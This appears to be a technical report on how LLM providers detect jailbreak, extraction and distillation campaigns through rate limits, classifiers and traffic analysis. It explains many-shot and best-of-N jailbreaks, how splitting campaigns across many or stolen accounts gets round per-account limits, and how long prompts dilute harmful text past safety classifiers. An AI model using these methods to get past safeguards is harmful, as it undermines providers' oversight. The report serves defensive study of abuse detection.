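# Rate limiting and behavioural detection of jailbreak and data-extraction campaigns against LLM services

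## How an LLM service is queried and how abuse shows in its traffic

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to text. Most people who use a leading LLM do so through the company that trained it or a cloud company that resells it, without having their own copy. The company runs the model on its own servers and sells access through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which other software can call. Each call, or request, sends a prompt and returns a response. Both consist of tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of a word) that a language model reads and writes.

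Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can look for abuse in both the content of requests and the traffic data. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained for the purpose, can score the content for signs of harm. The traffic data shows how many requests come from one account, how similar they are, how often the model declines them, and which other accounts send the same thing. Rate limiting, which caps what an account may send in a given time, and behavioural detection, which searches for patterns of abuse, both rely on traffic data. How well they can work depends on what the provider knows about a request, which changes as the request moves through the system.

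### The path of one request

When a person types a question into a legal-advice app built on a commercial model, the request reaches the model's provider through the app developer's account. The provider knows the developer's billing details, past usage and the network addresses from which requests come. It may know nothing about the person typing, because thousands of people can share that account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its GPT models, recommends that they send a stable identifier for each end user, hashed so that it does not reveal an email address. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves the choice to the developer but notes that such identifiers let it pinpoint violations more precisely. When suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes a set threshold, OpenAI may suspend a single user if the developer supplies identifiers, or the entire organisation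 if the developer does not.

Traffic on an account with a known owner may not come from that owner. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials.

The request first reaches the edge, the servers that handle it before the model does any work. An outside company may run these servers. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other firms, decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's regional addresses in the United States and Europe, and it rejects oversized requests to Anthropic's own API before they reach the API servers. At this point nothing has assessed what the prompt means, but the provider has the account's key, the source address, the time of arrival and the size of the request. These details are enough to count requests, and a token bucket, a common kind of rate limiter, needs little more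 than the account's name and a running tally.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of a system developed at Anthropic. Its input classifier scores the prompt alone, before any response exists. To save money, the system runs a cheap classifier first and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate and more expensive one. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

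The model then runs to produce a response, a step called inference. At this point the provider can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, which are not available at the edge or to a separate input classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes, which are little more than weighted sums of those numbers, to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations, and their final system uses one as the first stage for all traffic.

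In the same system, the output check runs during inference. The classifier scores the response in batches of tokens as the model generates them, together with the prompt, so it can stop a response partway through. When a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI sometimes delays the start of the response until additional checks have finished, and if the response fails them, the user sees none of it.

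A request can therefore end without an answer because the model declines, which is a refusal in the strict sense, or because a classifier blocks the exchange. A flag is a classifier's mark that a request or response looks harmful, whether or not a block follows. Anthropic's API reports both refusals and blocks as "refusal" and adds a category to show which classifier intervened. The sample block in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has the category "cyber", 412 input tokens and no output tokens. The client receives the block as a normal response, not an error, and it still counts against the account's rate limits. Anyone counting refusals per account has to decide whether to include blocks.

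A provider has the most information about a request after it has sent the response, and it can then run slower analysis. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions and examines the summaries for account-level problems. The company also compares spikes in an account's activity with typical usage. Such findings can affect how a provider handles later requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk get a more conservative model, which refuses a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests, so the same prompt may succeed from one account and fail from another.

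### Jailbreaks, training-data extraction and distillation

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or configured to refuse. Some jailbreaks fit in one request, such as a many-shot jailbreak, which is a long prompt containing dozens to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Others take many requests, as in an iterative jailbreak search, where an automated process sends variants of one prompt until one succeeds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions one form, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations in the hope that one will work.

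Training-data extraction instead aims to make a model reproduce the parts of its training text that it has memorised. These might include a passage from a book or somebody's contact details.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes illicit when the provider has forbidden it, as in the campaigns that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to three Chinese AI laboratories. In this report, a campaign is a set of requests serving one abusive aim, whether they come from one account or many.

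Training-data extraction and distillation are easy to confuse, partly because companies use the same words for both. Anthropic writes of laboratories that "extract" Claude's capabilities, and one of the classifier categories in its API is named "reasoning_extraction", although it covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning, which is useful material for distillation. Training-data extraction recovers text that existed before the request, so comparing the response with the original document shows whether it succeeded. Distillation uses a model's responses to copy its abilities into another model. Those responses can be entirely new, so a filter that searches them for passages from the training data would do nothing against distillation. Its success shows only later, in how well the other model performs. Extraction can expose private or copyrighted text, while distillation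 gives a competitor cheap access to abilities that were expensive to develop and, Anthropic argues, produces models unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

### One request alone, or many together

Stateless detection judges each request alone. Stateful detection also uses earlier requests, from the same account or from others.

Anthropic gives an example of why providers need to examine patterns across requests as well as individual prompts. A prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. Thousands of office workers might type something similar, so there is no reason for a content classifier to flag it. But when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, somebody is probably collecting training material. A better classifier for single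 prompts would not detect this.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used difficult hacking exercises to test a monitor that scores one conversation at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those that attackers spread over separate accounts.

A provider can track repeated abuse while keeping little information between requests. OpenAI rates the risk of each request to GPT-5 and later models individually, then keeps track of the results. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. This tally does not require storing prompts, but comparing the wording of requests does, at least for a while. This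 has brought providers into conflict with customers who bought "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their prompts or responses. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models, saying that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing checks compatible with that promise evaluate each interaction individually, and previews a system that would look across related interactions without giving staff access to the text. Both companies have since moved towards storage controlled by the customer, with automated analysis of the stored data.

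### The traces in the traffic

Each kind of abuse tends to leave its own mark on the traffic, though ordinary customers can leave much the same mark.

| Trace | Abuse it may indicate | What a detector needs to see | Legitimate use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very long prompt | Many-shot jailbreak | One request | A contract or codebase pasted in for review |
| Many similar prompts | Iterative jailbreak search, distillation | A series of requests | A template run over a company's records |
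| Many refusals | Iterative jailbreak search | A series of responses | Defensive security work, biology research |
| Long verbatim outputs | Training-data extraction | One response, plus the original text for comparison | Quotation of a public-domain work |
| Many coordinated accounts | Distillation | Requests and account details from many accounts | Staff of one firm using the same tool |

Combining traces helps distinguish abuse from legitimate use. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats close similarity among rejected prompts as a strong indicator of iterative jailbreak attempts. This is sound because legitimate users usually show only one of the two signs. A firm that runs a template over its customer records sends thousands of near-identical prompts, but the model is unlikely to refuse them. A security researcher may meet many refusals, but usually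 for prompts on different subjects. Some legitimate customers will still send similar prompts that are often refused, and a large commercial service may have many such customers.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector's recall is the share of abusive accounts that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the chance that a flagged account is abusive, which matters most to whoever has to act on the alarm. It depends on both of those rates and on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive.

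Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and a detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 90 of the abusive accounts but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged accounts are abusive.

In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

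When *p* is tiny, higher recall barely improves precision. Catching all 100 abusive accounts would raise it only to about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct.

Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical actions by AI models, accounts for it by computing precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. Precision depends heavily on that rate. At 8%, the detector in the example would raise 72,000 correct alarms and 920 false ones, a precision of almost 99%, although the same detector's alarms were wrong eleven times out of twelve when abuse was rare. Published results therefore need to be interpreted in light of the mix of traffic used. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless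 conversations, which is a lot for an experiment but still a far higher share of abuse than one in 10,000. They report that the advantage of their stateful monitor narrows as the harmless background grows very large.

A false-positive rate per request affects many more honest customers than the same rate per account, because a busy account gives the detector many chances to be wrong. If a classifier mistakenly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests and its errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A single flag is therefore very weak evidence of abuse by such a customer. In a trial on real traffic, the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of requests, against 0.38% for an earlier generation. That is 500 flags per million requests instead of 3,800, an impressive reduction that still leaves a large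 service with many flags to handle.

Providers can tolerate low precision if an alarm leads first to another check. Suppose that a second test, applied to the 1,090 flagged accounts, retains 90% of the abusive ones and 1% of the legitimate ones. About 81 abusive accounts and 10 legitimate ones remain. This assumes that the two tests err independently, which they may well not, since a biology laboratory flagged by one classifier is likely to be flagged by the next. The penalty can also vary with the detector's confidence. OpenAI treats a delayed response as a mild first step and blocks a user completely only for violations in which it has high confidence. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, but only in the categories where it has measured few false positives.

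## Token buckets and what a per-user limit can stop

A rate limit avoids false alarms because it applies to every account, so nobody has to decide first who is abusive. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that the company uses them to protect against misuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of misuse is somebody flooding the API to overload it. Jailbreak searches and distillation are a different problem, because their operators want hundreds of thousands of answers and need the service to keep running.

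### What the published limits count

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three limits for each class of model: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. The company also caps monthly spending. OpenAI's standard limits cover requests and tokens per minute, with one token limit instead of two, and it also sets a monthly maximum. A request must fit within all of the provider's limits. The table gives the standard figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

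| Provider and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 input, 400,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 input, 1,000,000 output | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 input, 2,000,000 output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | $5,000 |
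| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 |

Customers move up the tiers automatically. OpenAI promotes them when their total purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. Anthropic promotes them based on usage history and account standing. It may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower limits than any in the table, and it describes this as part of its defence against fraud and abuse.

Both companies also restrict how fast usage can grow. Anthropic lets an organisation's usage of a model rise above its recent peak by only a set step each minute, so a quiet account cannot jump straight to its full allowance. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to the Grow tier's 40 million takes over two hours. These rules probably exist mainly to protect capacity, but they would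 also slow a thief who had taken over a dormant account with high limits.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, an algorithm long used in computer networks to control how fast a sender may transmit. The tokens in the bucket are unrelated to the tokens that a language model reads, so "credits" is a clearer name for them.

Each account has a bucket that holds at most *B* credits and refills at a rate of *r*. When a request arrives, the limiter first brings the balance up to date:

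credits = min(*B*, credits + *r* × elapsed time)

The elapsed time is the time since the previous update. Taking the minimum discards any credits above *B*, so an account cannot save up a month of unused allowance and use it in an afternoon. A request requires *c* credits. If credits ≥ *c* after the update, the limiter admits the request and subtracts *c*. Otherwise, it rejects the request and leaves the balance unchanged. It needs to store only two numbers per account, the balance and the time of the last update.

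The rate *r* caps the long-run average, and *B* caps the size of a burst. A cruder limiter would count the requests in each calendar minute, then reset to zero. With a limit of 50, it would let a client send 50 requests in the last second of one minute and 50 more in the first second of the next. A token bucket with *B* = 50 would be almost empty when the second batch arrived. Providers can also make the bucket much smaller than a minute's allowance. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

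Suppose every request uses one credit, and the bucket holds *B* = 50 credits and refills at *r* = 50 per minute, or one every 1.2 seconds. A client sends 60 requests at once when the bucket is full. It retries the rejected requests after 2 seconds, then after another 4 and another 8.

| Time (seconds) | Credits available | Requests sent | Admitted | Rejected | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
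| 0 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 14 | 6.67 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

Each rejected request gets a 429 error, "Too Many Requests", which Nottingham and Fielding's *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (2012) defined. The error may include a Retry-After header giving the number of seconds to wait. Waiting longer after each failure, as this client does, is called exponential backoff.

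Nine of the ten retries at 2 seconds fail because they all arrive together. To avoid this, OpenAI tells clients to treat the Retry-After value as a minimum and add a small random delay. One of its sample programs multiplies the wait by a random factor between two and four after each failure, and gives up after ten retries. On OpenAI's API, unlike in the table, rejected requests also count towards the limit, so a client that resends without pausing can keep itself locked out. Retrying does not help with some 429 errors. For example, an organisation that reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap gets a 429 with no Retry-After header, and its access returns on the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit.

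A limiter can reject excess traffic, but the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes two alternatives from networking. The limiter can hold the traffic until the bucket has refilled, or let it through marked as lower priority. Holding traffic requires somewhere to store it. An LLM provider that rejects a request with a 429 response leaves the client to wait instead.

### Paying for a response of unknown length

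If a provider counted only requests, a one-line question would use as much of a user's limit as an entire codebase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says a single request to that model can contain 922,000 input tokens. At the listed prices, which double for very long prompts, that input costs about $18, while a 20-token question costs a fiftieth of a cent. AWS's *Scaling and throughput best practices*, written for customers who use models through Amazon's cloud, warns that two workloads with the same request rate can consume very different amounts of capacity. One of Amazon's services for running models has token limits but no request limit.

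When a service limits both requests and tokens, the token limit is usually tighter. A customer in OpenAI's Build tier can send 5,000 requests per minute to GPT-6 Astra only if those requests average 200 tokens or fewer, so the request limit matters mostly for very short prompts.

Counting tokens is difficult because the algorithm needs the amount to deduct, *c*, when the request arrives. The provider can measure or estimate the prompt's length, but it cannot know the response's length until the model has finished. One solution is to deduct tokens for the longest response the client has allowed, set by the `max_tokens` parameter, and return the unused ones later.

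In an example from AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, a request has 4,000 input tokens that count towards the quota and allows up to 32,000 output tokens. Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, deducts 36,000 tokens from the quota at the start, but the model writes only 1,000. Bedrock counts each output token as five for this model, so the final deduction is 4,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 9,000, and it returns the other 27,000. The multiplier is as high as 15 for some Claude models.

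Reserving too many tokens limits how many requests honest customers can run at once. With a quota of 1,000,000 tokens per minute, only 27 such requests could start together. If the client lowered the maximum to 1,250 tokens, Bedrock would reserve 5,250 for each request and 190 could start. Each request would still end up using 9,000 tokens of quota, more than was reserved, because Bedrock applies the weight only to tokens the model has written. Requests that start within the quota can therefore finish above it. OpenAI uses a rougher rule, counting the larger of max_tokens and an estimate based on the number of characters in the request.

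The alternative is to count output tokens against the limit as the model writes them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Rate limits*, from when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was current, describes reserving tokens based on max_tokens and correcting the count at the end. Anthropic now counts output tokens in real time and ignores max_tokens. Customers no longer lose allowance to text that the model never writes, but a provider that counts this way has to decide what happens when the allowance runs out mid-sentence. On the Amazon service described in AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, generation stops and the customer gets a partial response.

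Token limits measure computing work, which can differ from the amount of text an account sends. Anthropic does not count input that it reads from a cache of already processed prompts. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, the customer can send 10 million input tokens per minute under a limit of 2 million. This is sensible for managing capacity, but for abuse detection it means that an account can send the same long opening thousands of times and use little of its input limit.

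### Whose requests to count together

The standard for the 429 code does not define how a server should identify users or count their requests, according to http.dev's *429 Too Many Requests*. A draft internet standard, Polli, Martinez and Miller's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026), calls the unit by which a server counts requests a "partition key", and each key has its own quota. A server might divide its capacity by user, application, resource or some combination of these. Whatever a provider chooses, it will treat some groups of people as one user and some individuals as several.

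| Count by | Several people who look like one | One person who looks like several |
|---|---|---|
| API key | All the users of an app that runs on one key | A customer who creates extra keys |
| Organisation | Everybody whom the customer serves | Somebody who registers several organisations |
| End-user identifier | People who share a login | Somebody who signs up to the same app again |
| Payment method | Departments with one company card | Somebody with several cards |
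| Network address | An office or university behind one address | Somebody who connects through several networks |

Anthropic and OpenAI both set their limits by organisation, and OpenAI also sets them by project, a subdivision of an organisation. Creating more API keys therefore does not raise a customer's limit. In *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer with several apps learns that the organisation's limit always applies. Customers can also divide their own allowance. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens per minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, so a runaway program there cannot use the whole allowance.

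Counting by organisation works badly for customers who serve many people through one account. In Anthropic's Start tier, all users of the legal-advice app mentioned earlier would share 4,000 requests per minute. A user who sends 50 requests per minute in search of a jailbreak would use just over 1% of that allowance, so the organisation's bucket may never run low. If the app is already close to its limit, that user's requests will cause errors for everybody else.

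The end-user identifiers described earlier let the provider tell these people apart. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session ID. Companies that sit between developers and model providers can pass the identifiers along, as Vercel does (*AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*). OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, passes on all of a customer's requests without identifiers under a single identity. This puts the customer's whole account at risk of being blocked.

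These identifiers help with detection and blocking, but OpenAI does not base its rate limits on them. It advises developers to cap each person's daily, weekly or monthly usage, and to cut off or manually review anyone who goes over. The provider also has to trust the developer to send accurate identifiers, so they don't help when the developer is the one abusing the service. Even with an honest developer, a blocked user who opens a new account in the app gets a new identifier. OpenAI tells developers that its blocks will be effective only if developers prevent this.

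Payment details and identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain. OpenAI advises developers to make users log in, and says requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. An IP address identifies API users much less reliably, because it often belongs to the developer's server.

### The ceiling for several accounts

Somebody with several accounts has several buckets. Suppose that there are *A* accounts, each with a bucket of size *B* that refills at rate *r*, and that every request costs one credit. Over a time *T*, one account can start with at most *B* credits and gain at most *rT* more. Each request uses one credit and the balance cannot fall below zero, so the account can make at most *B* + *rT* successful requests. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves the same bound for a sender on a network and extends it to a group of identical senders by multiplying both the bucket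 size and the rate. For all the accounts together,

maximum requests = *A*(*B* + *rT*).

They can reach this ceiling if every bucket is full at the start and none of them fills up again along the way. Rearranging the formula gives the shortest time in which they can send *N* requests:

*T* = (*N*/*A* − *B*)/*r*.

If *N*/*A* is no larger than *B*, the accounts can send everything at once.

An attack described later in connection with refusals used 660,000 requests. At the entry-level limit in Anthropic's earlier documentation (*r* = 50 requests per minute), and assuming that the bucket holds one minute's allowance (*B* = 50), one account would need (660,000 − 50)/50 = 13,199 minutes, or about 9.2 days, to send them. With 100 accounts, each would send 6,600 requests, which takes (6,600 − 50)/50 = 131 minutes, or about 2.2 hours. The initial burst saves each account only one minute. The campaign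 needs about 13,200 minutes of account time in total, and its operator can finish sooner by using more accounts.

At the Start tier's present limit of 4,000 requests per minute, a single account could finish the campaign in about 2.7 hours if the token and spending limits allowed it. Those two limits can make a large difference. Suppose a campaign of the same size uses one account in OpenAI's Build tier, sends short prompts to GPT-6 Astra and asks for 1,000 tokens each time. The request limit alone would let it finish in a little over two hours, but the token limit would extend that to 11 hours. At $50 per million output tokens, the responses would cost $33,000, which is 66 months of the tier's spending allowance.

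An operator with money would soon leave that tier, because $500 in purchases qualifies an organisation for Grow. Splitting the work across 100 accounts would also reduce the cost to $330 per account, which fits within one month's cap, but the total would still be $33,000 regardless of the number of accounts. Stolen accounts are valuable because someone else pays the bill and because they have higher limits.

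The formula also covers only one route into the service. Anthropic's Message Batches API, meant for large jobs, has separate limits and accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch. A provider has to add up the limits on every route to find out how much an account can send.

Providers can slow a long campaign without restricting short bursts by adding an hourly limit to a per-minute one. The draft by Polli and colleagues includes a sample policy of 50 requests per minute combined with 1,000 per hour. Under that policy, one account would need about 27 days to send the 660,000 requests, instead of 9 with the per-minute limit alone. A customer who sent 50 requests and then stopped would not reach the hourly limit. Lower limits for new accounts make it less useful to open many of them. If new accounts get a tenth of the normal rate, 100 of them can sustain only as much traffic as 10 established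 ones.

Slowing a campaign gives other checks time to find it. Nine days is long enough for a provider to summarise an account's activity and have somebody review it, but a campaign that lasts 2.2 hours may be over before a reviewer opens the case. The limiter itself does little to identify attackers. An attacker who keeps to 50 requests per minute for nine days never receives a 429, while an honest developer who carelessly starts a bulk job can receive dozens in the first minute. The draft by Polli and colleagues has separate error types for exceeding a quota and for a pattern of requests that suggests unintentional or malicious behaviour. Both can arrive as a 429, but the server needs only a count to send the first and must examine the pattern of requests to send the second. A limit means that abuse takes more time or more accounts, and the networks of fraudulent accounts behind the 2026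 distillation campaigns show that some operators will use more accounts.

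## Many-shot jailbreaking, where one prompt holds hundreds of examples

A many-shot jailbreak can succeed with a single request from one account, far below any rate limit. The prompt begins with hundreds of invented exchanges and ends with the question the attacker wants answered. Machine-learning researchers call each example in a prompt a "shot", hence the name.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model that sees a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word on the list. Similarly, hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests can lead the model to comply with one too, despite its safety training. The attack became practical as models gained larger context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once. Anthropic's 2024 post *Many-shot jailbreaking*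 gives window sizes of about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and a million or more for some models by April 2024.

### The original experiments

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) arranged hundreds of invented questions and answers as a dialogue, added a final question and sent everything as a single query. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent or deceptive content. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers on a test of malevolent personality traits. On openly harmful requests, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

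The researchers also ran the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of the requests against Claude 2.0. The best method in HarmBench's own tests of that model succeeded on 2%.

### The power law

More examples make the attack more likely to succeed, and Anil and colleagues found that the improvement follows a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful response | *n* examples)] = *Cn*^(−α) + *K*

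*P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response after *n* examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left side is large when the response is very unlikely and approaches zero as it becomes certain. *C* sets the starting level, α sets how quickly more examples help the attacker, and *K* is the floor, however many examples are used. If *K* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, with its height set by *C* and its slope by α.

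The table uses invented values, with *K* = 0, to show why the two parameters matter differently to a defender. The percentages are typical probabilities of the harmful response.

| Examples | *C* = 8, α = 0.5 | *C* = 16, α = 0.5 | *C* = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% |

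Doubling *C* makes the model look almost perfectly safe when the prompt contains one example, but the attacker can undo the change by using four times as many examples. Halving α has no effect with one example but a large effect with 256. If α fell to zero, extra examples would not help the attacker.

Anil and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good ones. This safety training mostly raised *C* and hardly changed α, even when it included many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. Harmless tasks follow power laws too, so training that stopped models from learning from examples could also damage an ability customers pay for. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α and needed fewer examples.

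Training looked more promising in a later experiment. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 conversations that included many-shot attacks followed by proper refusals. They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the provider strips the user's text of the special markers that separate speakers' turns. The slope became much flatter, and on some datasets it disappeared. On one set of harmful questions with 48 examples in the prompt, two LLM judges found 54% and 56% of the original model's responses appropriate, compared with 98% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model was no worse at learning a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

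Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it included attacks written for a service that strips the markers. But their model could read only 8,192 tokens, so they could not test whether the slope stays flat across hundreds of examples.

### What the simple account misses

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. The paper tested whether models learn harmful behaviour from harmful examples and whether the number of examples decides the outcome, as the power law suggests. The tests covered Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 clearly harmful final questions. Prompts of the same length held 128, 512 or 2,048 examples.

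Instructions at the start of the prompt changed the pattern. With a safe instruction, models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. With malicious instructions, attack success rose early, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. A single power law cannot describe a curve that changes direction twice, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted harmful responses, while the power law describes the probability of a particular response.

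In the Llama models, examples with harmless questions and answers were at least as effective as harmful ones. Before its instruction training, however, Llama-3.1-8B resisted the harmless examples and was more vulnerable to the harmful ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models acquire a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. The topic of the examples also made little difference, whereas Anil and colleagues had found that varied topics helped. Kim and colleagues think the results may differ because they used public datasets, while the earlier team generated new examples.

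The final question was harmful in all of these tests. A detector that checks only for a long run of harmful answers could miss some attacks, so it should also score the final question separately.

### Why a request counter sees only one

A many-shot jailbreak with 256 examples puts them all in one prompt, so a request counter goes up by only one. People sometimes describe hundreds of near-identical short prompts as the signature of this attack, but such a stream points instead to an iterative jailbreak search or to distillation. An attacker may reuse the same examples with several final questions, but the attack does not depend on it.

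A token limit is unlikely to stop a many-shot prompt, although it does count the prompt's length. A 70,000-token prompt uses 3.5% of the input tokens that Anthropic's Start tier allows per minute, and 0.025% of the requests. A customer could send 28 such prompts every minute without reaching the token limit.

Length is still a useful first filter, because it is easy to measure and the attack requires a long prompt. The repeated dialogue format is a more specific signal, and Anil and colleagues point out that a provider could monitor for it. A simple detector could count how often questions and answers alternate inside a user's message, measure how much of the message they fill, and check whether the message ends with an unanswered question. It should look for the regular alternation rather than particular speaker labels, since the slope of the power law was about the same when the researchers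 changed the labels.

Knowing where the text came from also helps. In 2024, Anil and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history, so the basic attack required API access. Software that uses an API often resends the earlier turns of a conversation with each new request. A provider that stores its responses could check whether the model wrote the assistant's turns, but not for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

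### Classifying the whole prompt

A content classifier can look for harm directly if it reads the whole prompt. One that reads only the first few hundred tokens will miss the final question. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) reports this problem in a test of whether answers matched their source documents, where a 256-token cut-off removed the question and answer from every input longer than 1,000 tokens.

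Classifiers can also struggle when they read the whole prompt, because developers usually train and test them on short texts. kNNGuard compares a model's activations for a new prompt with those for a bank of reference prompts. When the reference prompts had at most 256 tokens and the new prompts had more than 1,000, one part of the system scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

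In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the problem more broadly with 15 classifier configurations. They placed a harmful passage among harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76% to 25%. When they repeated the harmful passage to fill the whole length, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. The main problem is therefore dilution, since the classifiers attend less to a harmful passage as the harmless text around it grows.

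The second result is more relevant to the usual many-shot jailbreak, in which harmful exchanges fill the prompt. It is probably only a rough guide to recall, because real attacks contain hundreds of different exchanges. Results also varied widely between classifiers. In the harder test with Wikipedia text, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B still detected 69% of harmful samples at the greatest length, while ShieldGemma-9B detected none.

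One remedy is to divide the prompt into pieces and classify each one, so that a harmful passage makes up more of the classifier's input. With settings adjusted for length, this improved the average result of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks. But each additional piece adds another chance of error. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is 0.1% per piece, a harmless 32,768-word prompt cut into 64 pieces has about a 6% chance of being flagged. Dividing the prompt also hides the repeated format, so a provider would need to check for that separately.

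### Legitimate prompts that look the same

Customers have good reasons to send long prompts full of repeated exchanges. A company may paste a year of support chats and ask for a summary. A developer may include hundreds of labelled examples to teach the model a sorting task, which is in-context learning used as intended. An AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, often sends its whole history of actions and results with each request.

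| Feature | Many-shot jailbreak | Chat transcript | Labelled examples | Agent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | Yes | Often | Often | Often |
| Regular alternation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ends with another item of the same kind | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Harmful answers throughout | Usually | Rarely | In safety work | Rarely |
| Final request seeks harmful help | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

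Safety research is the hardest legitimate use to distinguish from an attack. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about 12 hand-labelled examples so that it could tell refusals from harmful responses when judging their results. A content moderation team could easily send several hundred. Their prompt would differ from the attack only in asking for a label.

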